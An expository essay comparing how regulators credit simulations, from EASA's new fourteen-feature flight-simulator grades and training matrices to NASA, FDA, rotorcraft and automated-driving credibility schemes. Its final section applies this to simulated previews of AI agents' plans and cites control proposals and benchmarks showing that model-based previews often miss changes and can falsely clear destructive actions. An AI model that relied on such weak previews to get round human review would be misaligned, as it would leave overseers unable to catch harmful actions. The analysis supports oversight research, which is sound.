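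The certificate does not show whether the data came from flight tests or from the manufacturer's engineering simulator. That information is in the validation data roadmap, so a specific grade does not rule out the kind of shared error that could have hidden the 737 trim-wheel fault.

Some permissions also remain outside the fourteen grades. An existing Level D simulator can be graded specific for every feature whether or not it has qualified for upset training. If it hasn't qualified, the authority records the restriction in a separate box. Two simulators with identical signatures can therefore differ in whether they may be used for upset training, one of the most demanding tasks in the syllabus.

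### Testing the old ladder

European rules for basic licences and instrument ratings will still refer to types and levels, so the new regulation includes a table, with a version for aeroplanes, that translates between these and the new feature grades. Under point FCL.036, a device can be used in place of one with an old level if each of its grades is at least as high as the one the table lists for that level.

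| Feature | FNPT I | FNPT II | FTD 2 | Level B standard | Level C | Interim Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight deck layout and structure | G | G | S | S | S | S (interim) | S |
| 2. Flight control forces and hardware | G | G | R | R | S | S (interim) | S |
| 3. Flight control systems operation | G | G | S | S | S | S (interim) | S |
| 4. Aircraft systems | N | G | S | S | S | S (interim) | S |
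| 5. Performance and handling on the ground | N | G | N | R | S | S (interim) | S |
| 6. Performance and handling in ground effect | N | G | G | R | S | S (interim) | S |
| 7. Performance and handling out of ground effect | G | G | G | R | S | S (interim) | S |
| 8. Sound | N | G | G | G | R | S (interim) | S |
| 9. Vibration | N | N | N | R | R | S (interim) | S |
| 10. Motion | N | N | N | R | S | S (interim) | S |
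| 11. Outside view | N | G | N | G | R | S | S |
| 12. Navigation | R | R | S | S | S | S | S |
| 13. Atmosphere and weather | N | G | N | G | S | S | S |
| 14. Operating sites and terrain | N | G | N | G | S | S | S |

If the levels form a consistent ranking, each device should match or beat the one below it on every feature. This holds for the full flight simulators. Level D exceeds Level C only in sound, vibration and the outside view, and Level C is at least as good as Level B on every feature. Level A has no column because the translation table omits it, but the regulation lists a signature for existing Level A simulators elsewhere, and that signature fits below Level B's.

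The levels can be ranked in order except for the FTD 2 and the FNPT II. The FTD 2 is better on the cockpit, both control features, aircraft systems and navigation, while the FNPT II is better on ground handling, the outside view, weather and terrain. They tie on the other five features. An authority that ranked either device above the other would be wrong for some tasks.

For helicopters, the regulation grades an existing FTD 3 higher than a Level B full flight simulator for both the outside view and weather, even though FTDs are the category below full flight simulators. The full flight simulator has the better cockpit, and the FTD has no motion.

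Apart from these splits, the old order holds up well. The stronger complaint against levels is that a device that falls between two of them gets credit only for the lower one.

FTD 1 has no equivalent signature. The old standard did not specify which aircraft system an FTD 1 had to simulate, so one device might simulate the fuel system and another the hydraulics, which is probably why no single signature could describe them all. The operator of an FTD 1 can get a signature only through a full evaluation against the new standard.

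The interim column requires specific grades for sound, vibration and the outside view, while an ordinary Level C simulator needs only representative grades. Taken literally, this means a finished Level C simulator would not be good enough to replace an unfinished one. This may be a drafting error.

To replace an old level, a device must match the grades and have tactile hardware, meaning controls the pilot can physically touch. For flying by hand, the forces on the main controls must change with the flight conditions, unless the device ranks below an FNPT II. If the course trains two pilots to work as a crew, the certificate must also list that capability.

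### Matching two tasks to a device

For type ratings, EASA wrote training matrices, which are tables that give the lowest acceptable grade for each feature in each task. Each task has a "T" row, with the grades needed to introduce the task, and a "TP" row, with the grades needed to train a pilot to proficiency. The FAA makes a similar distinction with the "t" mark for its Level 7 device.

The table below shows two tasks from EASA's *Draft Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM)* (2025): holding, in which a pilot flies a racetrack pattern while waiting to continue, and a normal landing after an instrument approach. EASA published this draft before incorporating comments from its 2024 consultations, so the final grades may differ. The last column describes a hypothetical device with an excellent flight model and outside view but no motion or vibration.

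| Feature | Holding, T | Holding, TP | Landing, T | Landing, TP | Invented fixed device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight deck | G | R | R | S | S |
| 2. Control forces | G | R | R | S | S |
| 3. Control systems | G | R | R | S | S |
| 4. Aircraft systems | R | S | R | S | S |
| 5. Handling on the ground | N | N | R | S | S |
| 6. Handling in ground effect | N | N | R | S | S |
| 7. Handling out of ground effect | G | R | R | S | S |
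| 8. Sound | N | G | G | R | R |
| 9. Vibration | N | N | N | R | N |
| 10. Motion | N | N | N | S | N |
| 11. Outside view | N | N | R | S | S |
| 12. Navigation | R | S | R | S | S |
| 13. Weather | G | R | G | R | R |
| 14. Terrain | N | N | R | R | R |

A device qualifies for a task only if all fourteen of its grades meet the minimum, so a high grade for one feature cannot make up for a low grade for another. The next table applies this rule to the invented device and to older devices, using the signatures the regulation assigns to them.

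| Device | Holding, T | Holding, TP | Landing, T | Landing, TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNPT II | Fails on aircraft systems | Fails on 7 features | Fails on 9 | Fails on all 14 |
| FTD 2 | Fails on weather | Fails on handling out of ground effect and weather | Fails on 6 | Fails on 10 |
| Level B | Passes | Fails on weather | Fails on view and terrain | Fails on 9 |
| Level C | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails on view |
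| Level D | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Invented fixed device | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails on vibration and motion |

The invented device gains the most from the new system. Under the translation table, it could replace an FTD 2 or an FNPT II, but not a Level B simulator, because it doesn't move. Under the matrix, a trainee could use it to finish learning to fly holding patterns and begin learning to land, which the draft does not allow in a Level B simulator.

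The strict rule also has some awkward results. The FNPT II and the FTD 2 each miss the minimum for introducing holding by a single feature that the other has. If one machine has both qualifications for the same aircraft type, the authority merges its certificates and keeps the higher grade for each feature. The merged signature then meets the minimum, although the machine is unchanged.

An FTD 2 does especially badly because its assigned grade for weather is "none". The draft requires at least generic weather even for learning to handle a fuel-system fault, so this grade would exclude an FTD 2 from almost the whole matrix, including the systems training it is best at. Many FTD 2s probably simulate wind and temperature well, but authorities assign each device's signature by copying grades from a table based on its old level, and that table cannot reflect anything a particular device does beyond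 its level.

European rules let experienced pilots complete zero flight time courses in a Level C simulator, so regulators accept it for landing training. Under the draft matrix, the same simulator could introduce landings but not complete the training, because its outside view is assigned only the grade "representative", which is below the minimum for completion. If the final matrix keeps this minimum, a pilot could finish landing training in that simulator on an old-style course but not on a task-to-tool course.

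Operators can avoid both problems by continuing to use a device under its old level or by asking the authority to evaluate it against the new standard and award the grades it earns.

### How a course can go below 16 hours

European rules require at least 16 hours in a full flight simulator, regardless of how a training organisation uses them. EASA's proposal would allow fewer hours for an organisation that designs its type-rating course by the task-to-tool method.

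First, the organisation analyses what the pilot must be able to do at the end of each task. It then uses the matrix to set a minimum signature for the task, and assigns the task to a device that meets it. So the time in a device equivalent to a full flight simulator depends on how many tasks need one.

In the draft matrix, many training tasks do not need motion. A trainee can reach proficiency without it in dealing with electrical and hydraulic faults, smoke and cabin fires, in holding, and even in flying an instrument approach by hand with all engines working. Take-offs, landings, windshear and most missed approaches need motion graded "specific". Stall and upset recovery need that grade for every feature except sound, even for a first lesson.

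Suppose a conventional course has 12 hours in a fixed device and 20 in a full flight simulator, and 7 of those 20 hours go on system faults, holding and routine approaches. If the organisation moves those 7 hours to a fixed device with good enough grades, it needs the full flight simulator for only 13 hours. The pilot would still train for 32 hours. (These figures are invented.)

This is a sensible saving if the trainee learned nothing from the motion during those 7 hours. But the 16-hour rule gave trainees some spare time in the most realistic device, where an instructor could have them practise a weak landing again. A course designed to the minimum may lose that spare time. The authority that approves the course can require it, and must also check that each device is adequate for the programme.

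The method does not allow time in cheaper, unqualified equipment to count towards a course's minimum simulator hours. The regulation lets trainees use this equipment, which it calls "other training devices", for tasks such as calculating take-off performance.

The regulation is less flexible about tests than about training. It removes levels from new certificates but still requires a full flight simulator, one of the old device categories, for testing several dangerous events. These include windshear close to the ground and an engine failure just after the pilot can no longer safely stop on the runway. Instructors may not practise these events in the aeroplane either.

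### Where the grades came from

The aeroplane matrix has about 60 graded tasks, each with two rows of fourteen grades, or roughly 1,700 decisions in all. EASA followed the task-by-task approach of ICAO's working group, and a European rulemaking group contributed to the drafts. EASA then revised its concept in response to written comments and held workshops with industry and national authorities between June 2023 and December 2024. *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2024-101* (2024) presented the rules for task-to-tool courses for comment in one of those consultations.

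EASA mentions no transfer experiments in its account of this process, and nobody could have run one for each of the 1,700 grades. The grades are expert judgements, like the levels before them, but they are more detailed and easier to challenge. An instructor who thinks a task needs better sound can now question a single cell in the matrix instead of the whole standard.

Some of the draft's choices agree with the research on motion. A device used to introduce a normal take-off needs no motion, but one used to introduce an engine failure during take-off needs representative motion. That fits the theory that motion helps most with disturbances the pilot didn't cause. Others are harder to explain. A pilot needs representative motion to complete training in steep turns, although the pilot starts the turn and knows what is coming.

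The rule that every feature must pass separately also assumes that one feature can't make up for another. In the Volpe Center's experiments, experienced pilots with a modern visual system gained little from motion, which suggests that a good view can partly replace it. The matrix doesn't allow for this substitution. EASA's matrices are a recognised way to comply with the law, not the law itself, so an organisation that wants to substitute one feature for another must persuade its authority to accept a different method.

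Halldale's *Task to Tool* reports that authorities are expected to give more weight to demonstrated training effectiveness, perhaps using measurements of where pilots look and how hard they are working. These measurements would help improve lessons but would not replace a test in the aircraft.

### Virtual reality and the devices that did not fit

Virtual-reality trainers showed most clearly that the old categories had gaps. The European standards were written for simulators with a physical cockpit and a display outside its windows. A virtual-reality headset can show both. A mixed-reality headset combines computer images with a camera view of the real controls, so pilots can see their own hands.

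AIN's *EASA Illuminates Path Wider AR and VR Sim Approvals* (2023) explains that authorities compared each such device with the existing standard, identified the requirements that did not fit, and wrote special conditions to replace them. This was faster than changing the standard. In April 2021 EASA issued its first certificate for a virtual-reality helicopter trainer, a Robinson R22 device made by the Swiss company now called Loft Dynamics. It qualified as an FNPT II.

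EASA (2023) published special conditions for headsets in March 2023. EASA's *Publication of FSTD Special Conditions development and assessment process* offered the same procedure to national authorities as a guideline. It also covers new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis.

The tests cover faults that a headset can have but a projector cannot. According to Halldale's *EASA Publishes FSTD Process for A/M/V/XR and eVTOL Special Conditions*, evaluators check that the virtual cockpit lines up with the physical one, so that a pilot reaching for a switch finds it where it appears to be. They also measure how far the picture lags behind the pilot's head movements. If the trainer has a motion platform, they check that the headset does not register the platform's movement as the pilot's. Pilots and instructors from industry and the authority then fly the device to judge whether it can support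 the intended training.

That last step goes further than ordinary qualification because it addresses training directly. It still relies on opinions pilots form in the simulator, so it does not measure transfer.

In June 2025 (TechBriefly, *EASA certifies mixed reality headset for pilot training*, 2025), a mixed-reality trainer for the Diamond DA42 light twin became the first of its kind to qualify in Europe. Brunner built the simulator and Varjo supplied the headset, according to Auganix's *Varjo XR-4 Headset Powers First EASA-Qualified Mixed Reality Flight Simulator*. The device qualified as an FNPT II, a level that requires only a generic outside view. If the headset's view is much better than that, the qualification level doesn't show it.

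Special conditions got these devices into service but left their use unclear. Dransfield said that owners can learn what training such a device may support only through long discussions with the authorities. The new standard has its own provisions for headsets and touchscreen cockpits, according to EASA (2026), so future devices should need special conditions less often. An authority must evaluate existing devices against the new standard before they can receive a signature, because their old levels don't reliably indicate what they contain.

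Under the rule on tactile hardware, a trainer in which the pilot presses virtual switches in mid-air could not replace a device at any of the old levels, however good its visual display.

### The inspector who wants to see Level D

Dransfield described a problem that could arise even with a perfectly good simulator. EASA requalifies a simulator in Singapore and issues the new certificate with fourteen grades. An inspector from another country then asks for the Level D certificate, which the operator does not have. The inspector's country requires a Level D simulator for the training and accepts EASA's qualification only if the certificate is marked "Level D".

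Dransfield said that a mechanism exists but the difficulty is communicating it. The translation table shows that a simulator with fourteen specific grades is equivalent to Level D, but the table is European law and does not bind the inspector. The inspector's authority would have to adopt the table, change its own rules or accept a letter from EASA.

Many countries could face this question. Halldale's *The Elephant in the Flight Simulator* gives Dransfield's estimate that the Asia-Pacific region has 318 full flight simulators and 20 authorities that qualify, approve or evaluate devices. Almost all of those authorities base their standards on EASA's, the FAA's or ICAO's, or accept one of those standards as an alternative. Thailand's regulator, CAAT, issued its *GM for Aeroplane FSTD* (2026) in July 2026, the same month as EASA's new standard, and it still sorts devices by level.

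The problem will grow slowly, because operators can keep the old levels for their existing simulators, though not for new ones. Every European certificate must move to the new format by 30 October 2029, but the form has a space for the old type and level if the operator has not asked for a signature. An operator that trains pilots from several countries may therefore have good reason not to ask for one.

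The inspector's question also shows why levels are useful. An airline can write "Level D" in a contract, and a regulator on another continent will know roughly what it means. A single letter is also easy to remember and copy correctly. Fourteen features with four possible grades each allow 4¹⁴ combinations, or about 268 million. Most will never be used, but an examiner comparing two rows of fourteen letters can easily miss an important difference.

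The numbered levels are less useful abroad. Varjo's *Certified VR XR flight simulators* lists a Leonardo helicopter trainer that has qualified as Level 7 with the FAA and Level 3 with EASA.

Giving the most common signatures short names would keep most of the benefits of both systems. ICAO's seven standard types work similarly. EASA's 2020 proposal would have kept the familiar names. The objection that these names would restrict the signature seems answerable, because the law could have based training permissions on the grades and used the names only as labels.

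Rules based on grades can also be much shorter than the matrices and quick for an instructor to check. The new regulation lets a student count up to 10 hours in simulators towards a private helicopter licence if at least five are in a device that represents the helicopter used for the test. Under EASA's draft guidance, such a device should have a grade of at least "representative" for each of the first seven features, plus any cues the lesson needs.

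The United States does not appear to be planning a similar change. The FAA's levels are set out in Part 60, so replacing them would require a public rulemaking, and the agency does not seem to have proposed one. Its 2016 revision drew on ICAO's manual but added a level. The FAA has also qualified headset-based trainers, such as the Leonardo device, within its existing levels. EASA says it is the first agency to implement elements of ICAO's current manual.

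An operator that serves both markets will therefore need two descriptions of the same simulator. For a new Level D machine this is mostly extra paperwork, since its European signature should be rated specific for every feature. It will be harder for a device like the invented fixed trainer. In Europe its operator could use the matrix to show which tasks the device supports, but in the United States the device would first have to fit one of the FAA's levels.

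## Crediting a simulation as evidence for a decision

Authorities credit a training simulator for what pilots learn in it. A pilot who learns something slightly wrong can still notice the difference in the aircraft and adjust. Engineers also use simulations to decide whether a design is safe or an action should go ahead. They credit those simulations for their predictions, so any error in a prediction carries into the decision.

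The invented jet from the take-off test needs 1,400 metres to reach 146 knots, and a simulator passes with any distance from 1,330 to 1,470 metres. Suppose one passes with 1,340. The error does little harm to a pilot's training, because pilots raise the nose when the airspeed reaches 146 knots, wherever on the runway that happens. But an airline that used the same simulator to decide whether the jet can reach 146 knots within 1,380 metres would get the wrong answer. The simulator would show 40 metres to spare, while the real aircraft would need 20 metres more than the limit.

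The direction of the error also matters more for a decision than it does under the FAA's tolerance, which is the same on both sides. The airline loses some business if the simulator overestimates the distance, but an underestimate could cause an accident.

A pilot's test in a simulator is also a prediction, but regulators supplement it with supervised flying. Someone who approves a spacecraft design, or an AI system's plan after seeing a simulated preview of it, may have no similar safeguard.

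### NASA's eleven factors

NASA developed its standard for simulations in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessed possible damage to its heat shield with a model whose test data covered only pieces of debris much smaller than the piece that struck the shuttle.

Under NASA's current *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), a project can begin with two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how much the simulation influences the decision and one for how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong. Influence is highest, or "controlling", when the project has no other information. In NASA's suggested matrix, a controlling simulation is a clear candidate for the full standard even if the worst outcome is a minor injury. A simulation with moderate influence is a clear candidate only if the outcome could be catastrophic, such as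 a death.

Engineers then grade eleven factors from 0, meaning insufficient evidence, to 4.

| Stage | Factor | What engineers assess |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Data pedigree | Whether they can trace the model's data back to the real system |
| | Verification | Whether the program does its calculations correctly |
| | Validation | How well, and over what range, the results match the real system |
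| | Technical review | Who reviewed the model and how independent they were |
| | Process management | How carefully the team controlled its work |
| Using the model | Use assessment | How close this use is to validated conditions and earlier uses |
| | Input pedigree | Whether they can trace the inputs for this analysis |
| | Uncertainty | How thoroughly the team has estimated the possible error in the answer |
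| | Robustness | How well the team knows which inputs change the answer most |
| | Technical review | Who reviewed this analysis and how independent they were |
| | Process management | How carefully the team controlled this analysis |

Validation at grade 4 requires every output to match measurements from the real system across its full operating range. Grade 3 allows a representative environment and covers only the important outputs. Grade 2 allows measurements from a similar system, and grade 1 requires only a sound concept. From grade 2 upwards, engineers may instead compare the model with a more detailed simulation that already holds the same grade.

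Until 2024, NASA used a single assessment to grade both how a model was built and how it was used. It separated the two because some teams only build models and others only use them. The split also makes it harder for a careless analysis to seem credible just because it uses a well-built model.

NASA tells engineers not to combine the grades or compare one factor with another, since excellent record-keeping can't make up for missing test data. It suggests plotting each factor's grade against its target grade on a bar chart or a radar chart, which has one spoke for each factor. A manager can then see at once that validation, for example, reached 2 when the target was 3. The report must also give the uncertainty in the result or state plainly that no estimate exists.

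Engineers may use a model outside its validated range, but they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this might affect the result.

The standard doesn't require any particular grade. A project can accept a 1 for validation if it reports the 1 honestly, so protection depends on a manager being willing to act on a low grade. The minimum test for a match is also weak. It requires only that the uncertainty range around the simulation's result overlap the range around the measurement, and wide ranges overlap easily. A project that wants a stricter test has to write one into its own acceptance criteria.

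### V&V 40 and medical devices

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) applies similar reasoning to medical devices in its verification and validation standard, V&V 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises the standard and built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its guidance for manufacturers who submit simulation results as evidence.

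A manufacturer first states the question to be decided. It then defines the model's context of use, which is exactly what the model will contribute and what other evidence will be used with it. Next it rates the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could cause. A higher risk requires more rigorous evidence for the model, and the manufacturer sets goals for that evidence before judging whether it has met them.

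The FDA guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* points out, excludes standalone machine-learning models. This is probably because engineers have much stronger grounds to trust a model between the points they have tested when it is based on physical laws than when it has only learned patterns from data.

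### One decision, with and without other evidence

In this invented example, a company wants to sell a thinner version of a metal plate that holds a broken thigh bone together. The question is whether the plate will last until the bone heals, including in patients who load it 20 per cent more than the standard amount. If a plate breaks, the patient needs another operation.

The metal can withstand repeated stress of up to 500 megapascals (MPa). The company's model predicts a peak of 410 MPa at the standard load and 492 MPa at the higher one. On the old, thicker plate, engineers measured stress up to 10 per cent higher than the model predicted.

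| | Model with laboratory tests | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| What the model contributes | Identifies the plate size most likely to break, and predicts its stress | Predicts the stress on which approval depends |
| Other evidence | Six plates of that size survive a million load cycles at the higher load | None |
| Influence | Low to medium | High |
| Harm if the decision is wrong | Another operation | Another operation |
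| What the company must show about the model | It ranks the sizes correctly and is roughly right about stress | Its error on the thin plate, under every important kind of load, is small enough to leave a margin |

With the laboratory tests, the case for approval is fairly good. The six surviving plates prove little alone, because even if one plate in five would break, all six would survive about a quarter of the time. But the model also predicts survival, and the model and the tests would mostly be wrong for different reasons, since a mistake in the model's equations cannot keep a real plate from breaking. The tests are not fully independent of the model, because the company used it to choose which size to test, so the reviewer should check the model's ranking of sizes with particular care.

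Without the tests, the predicted stress of 492 MPa is no longer good enough. If the true stress is 10 per cent higher, it is 541 MPa and the plate may break. The 10 per cent figure is doubtful because it comes from a thicker plate that bends less.

The company could measure the strain on the thin plate and try to show that the model's error is below about 1.6 per cent, which would be difficult. It could also ask for a narrower approval. For patients who load the plate no more than 10 per cent above the standard amount, the worst-case stress is 496 MPa, just under the limit, provided that new measurements confirm the 10 per cent error for the thin plate. The model is the same in both columns, but the decision depends on it to a different degree in each.

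The method's requirements are strictest when a simulation is the only evidence, and often it is the only evidence because nobody can run the test. Under NASA's definitions, a simulation is controlling if the project has no information from the real system, a similar system or another model. If the definitions are taken literally, such a simulation can hardly score above 1 for validation, because every higher grade requires a comparison with one of those three. The decision-maker then has to refuse, narrow the decision as the plate company could, or accept the risk knowingly.

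### Certifying helicopters partly by simulation

Some of the flight tests for certifying a helicopter are dangerous. In one, the pilot takes off from a confined area, loses an engine and must land back in the same small space. A European research project, Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation (RoCS), worked out how a pilot in a simulator might supply some of the evidence that such tests provide. The Politecnico di Milano led the project from 2019 to 2023 under an agreement with EASA. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, one aim was to limit hazardous flight tests for the next generation of tiltrotors.

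Engineers using the RoCS process start from one paragraph of the certification rules. They decide how much the simulation will influence the finding, how far it must predict beyond the flight-test data, and how confident they can be in the result. The project calls this approach "adaptive fidelity". *Preliminary guidelines for a requirements-based approach to certification by simulation for rotorcraft* explains that sufficient fidelity depends on the task and therefore on the requirement, so a model could be good enough to show compliance with one paragraph but not another.

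The process still includes flight tests. *Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation and Analysis*, the project's book, describes how engineers use measurements from the real aircraft to develop and validate both the flight model and the simulator. Engineers can reduce flight testing by flying the safer tests and using the simulation to extend the results to the dangerous ones. This extrapolation is also the weak point, because a helicopter close to its limits may behave in ways that gentler flights do not reveal.

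Unlike the bone plate simulation, a simulation with a pilot in it must predict how the pilot and the helicopter behave together, so the picture, the control forces and the motion matter as well as the flight model. A skilled pilot who unconsciously compensates for a fault in the simulator could make the helicopter look easier to land than it is, and that result could be used as evidence that the helicopter is safe.

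### Virtual testing of automated vehicles

A company cannot drive a self-driving car through every dangerous situation on a real road, so much of the evidence comes from simulation. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) notes that earlier UN rules on emergency braking, lane keeping and driver assistance accept virtual tests if the manufacturer validates them against physical ones.

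In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News (2026) reported that both require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including any virtual testing tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

Countries still have to put the texts into effect. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country in the agreement behind the global regulation starts its own process for adopting some or all of it into national law. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a different agreement, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the text on 30 July. The regulation will enter into force six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth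 of them object.

The global regulation requires a manufacturer to test its automated driving system in simulation, on a track and in the real world, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says the manufacturer must also show that all three methods are credible. It is sensible to include track tests in this requirement, because an empty track with a dummy pedestrian is also a simulation of a street, and a car that stops for the dummy might not stop for a child running out between parked vans.

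The rules contain few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), authorities would judge whether each test environment was suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

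The authority may also run some of its checks virtually. An explanatory proposal from the European Commission, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), allows virtual confirmatory tests, which should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. If the assessor ran those tests on the manufacturer's tools, any error in the tools would affect both the assessor's results and the manufacturer's, much as a flight simulator shares the errors of the aircraft manufacturer's model it uses. The assessor can use track and road tests to find such errors.

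A simulation can match reality closely and still support a false conclusion. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, treats agreement with reality as only one part of the evidence. The conclusion also depends on which scenarios the testers chose, how they decided whether a run had passed, and what they left out.

The survey gives an example from Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars. Its virtual tests permit idealised perception, meaning the driving software can receive correct information about its surroundings without having to detect anything. A good result shows that the car reacts well when its software has been given correct information about a pedestrian, but not that its cameras would detect the pedestrian at night. Euro NCAP combines these tests with physical ones, and the result is sound as long as nobody uses it to support a broader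 claim.

Regulators are now discussing virtual tests for other UN vehicle rules. At a May 2026 workshop, most participants wanted to build on the automated-driving text, but they still had to agree on safety margins and credibility levels, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | One overall grade or several? | Tied to a stated use? | Is real-world testing compulsory? |
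|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's standard | Eleven grades, which engineers must not combine | Yes, with a new results assessment for each use | No. Validation is compulsory, but a similar system or a more detailed model can stand in for the real one |
| V&V 40 and the FDA's guidance | No overall grade; a separate goal for each kind of evidence | Yes, through the context of use | No single test is compulsory, but a high-risk model will usually need real measurements |
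| RoCS | No overall grade; engineers judge each certification requirement separately | Yes, to one requirement at a time | Flight tests support the model, but simulation can replace some of them |
| UN automated-driving rules | No overall grade; the authority judges the whole safety case | Yes, to the claims in the safety case | Yes, on a track and in the real world |

None of these schemes gives a simulation a single grade that applies across decisions. Flight simulators can have one because their use hardly varies. Every Level D simulator represents one aircraft and supports much the same list of tasks, so the grade implies the use. A model of metal under stress might be used for a bone plate and then for a bridge, and a grade based on the plate would not apply to the bridge. Europe's new feature grades are closer to NASA's separate factors, although they still describe a device rather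 than a particular decision.

Flight simulator qualification is stronger than model credibility schemes in one respect, because the authority's own inspectors test the device. Credibility schemes depend more on what the model's developer reports. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examined five approaches, including an earlier European Commission regulation on driverless vehicles, and found few ways to verify developers' claims independently. This weakness matters more when an outside supplier provides part of the model, because the company submitting the evidence may not know how that part works.

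NASA's highest grade for technical review partly addresses the criticism, because independent reviewers must reproduce the results. But NASA doesn't require that grade, even when a simulation is the only evidence for a decision on which lives depend.

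## Deciding what credit to give a preview of an AI plan

An AI agent proposes to move a company's two million customer records from an old database to a new one. A simulator runs the plan first, and in the simulation every record arrives, the website keeps working and no customer loses data. Without this preview, the manager who approves the plan would have an engineer read the agent's commands, try them on a few hundred real records and watch the migration as it ran. The manager must decide which of those checks the preview can replace.

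The worst error is a false clearance, in which the preview shows no serious harm but the plan then causes it. That could destroy the records, whereas a false alarm only delays a good plan. The preview is evidence for a decision, like the simulations engineers use to approve a design.

### Proposals that rely on previews

Several proposals for controlling powerful AI systems separate planning from acting. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes one in which some AI models generate many plans, other systems compare and criticise them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. The planners must write their plans in a form that other systems can interpret, and that people can too, with some caveats. Comparing the plans requires predicting what each would do, and a simulated run is an obvious way to do that.

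*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives prediction a more formal role. It combines a world model, which predicts how an AI system's output would affect the world, with a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes. A verifier calculates how far the system meets the specification. The researcher davidad outlined a related design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. *Gaia Network a practical incremental pathway to open agency* quotes a summary of that design, which would use advanced AI to build a detailed simulation of the world and then verify inside it that a system avoids catastrophe. davidad now regards the Open Agency draft as largely outdated and has moved on to the Safeguarded AI programme.

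Modest previews already work. In *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), an agent that plans a day of driving around a simulated city can submit up to four plans. The software copies the current state of the city, keeps only what the agent could know, simulates each plan to the end of the day and recommends the cheapest one that succeeds. *SeerGuard* (2026) predicts the effect of an agent's next action on a phone so that it can stop the action if it is unsafe. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) explains that such predictions suit agents that use databases and online services because each call changes something the agent cannot see directly.

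Nobody seems to have proposed graded credit for these previews, meaning a rule that ties a preview's measured fidelity to the checks an approver may skip. Three schemes come close:

- *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 1, for example, is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. The levels grade the model and do not say what a preview made with it could replace.
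- Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels for learned simulators that test driving and robot software. At the lowest, the simulated world only has to look realistic. At the highest, developers must show that success in simulation predicts success in reality.
- *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) approves an agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its simulated tests, sends one that passes 80 to 95 per cent to a human reviewer, and blocks the rest. These tiers depend on the agent's score, so a dangerous agent could earn approval in an unrealistic simulator.

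The scheme applied to the database below is therefore constructed from the aviation procedure. Its grades, thresholds and data are invented, but the evidence on how well previews work is real.

### How well language models predict results

The cheapest way to preview a plan is to ask a language model what each action will do. ToolEmu (2023) used one language model to imitate the tools that another was using, and checked whether the failures that appeared could plausibly happen with real tools. An approver also needs to know whether a plan that passes in simulation will pass in reality, and *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that ToolEmu's check leaves that question open.

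*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the database example. The researchers gave seven leading models the exact contents of a small software system, an action, and the program code that would carry it out. Each model had to predict the system's reply and its new contents. The researchers then ran the code and compared the results with the predictions for 400 actions in 167 systems.

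| What the action really does | Predictions with exactly the right contents afterwards |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 99–100% |
| Changes something | 10–23% |
| Makes exactly one change | 36–72% |
| Makes five changes | 4% or less |

Many of the errors would be hard for an approver to spot. When an action made three or more changes and the predicted contents were wrong, four of the models still predicted the reply exactly in 50 to 64 per cent of cases. Such a preview could correctly predict the message "order cancelled" but miss the refund that should follow. For the larger changes, many models predicted no change, which makes a destructive action look harmless.

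The scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. Liu and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if any detail differed, including timestamps generated only when the code runs. They also ran the main tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. A small model they trained for the task scored 45.3 per cent overall, compared with 42.3 per cent for the best of the seven, but it too almost always failed on actions with five or more changes.

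*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers a wider range of work. It recorded the real results of actions AI agents took with search engines, websites, phones, computers and other tools, then asked models to predict 2,170 of those results. Another model compared each prediction with the real result and marked its quality from 0 to 100, so the scores are not percentages of correct predictions. The best average was 58.7. The best scores for particular kinds of work included 70.1 for calls to software tools, 54.7 for web pages and 37.8 for searches. Models did best on format and consistency and worst on facts, so a typical prediction looks like a real result but contains wrong information. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

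A realistic appearance can even mislead people who are choosing a simulator. Oefinger and colleagues compared two simulators that generate driving video, and the one with the better pictures was worse at showing what the driver's actions would do. Such simulators learn mostly from recordings of ordinary driving, so they have little basis for predicting the result of an unusual action. A model trained on a company's logs would have the same difficulty predicting the result of a command to delete a whole database, because the logs contain few examples.

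### Simulated tools, people and installations

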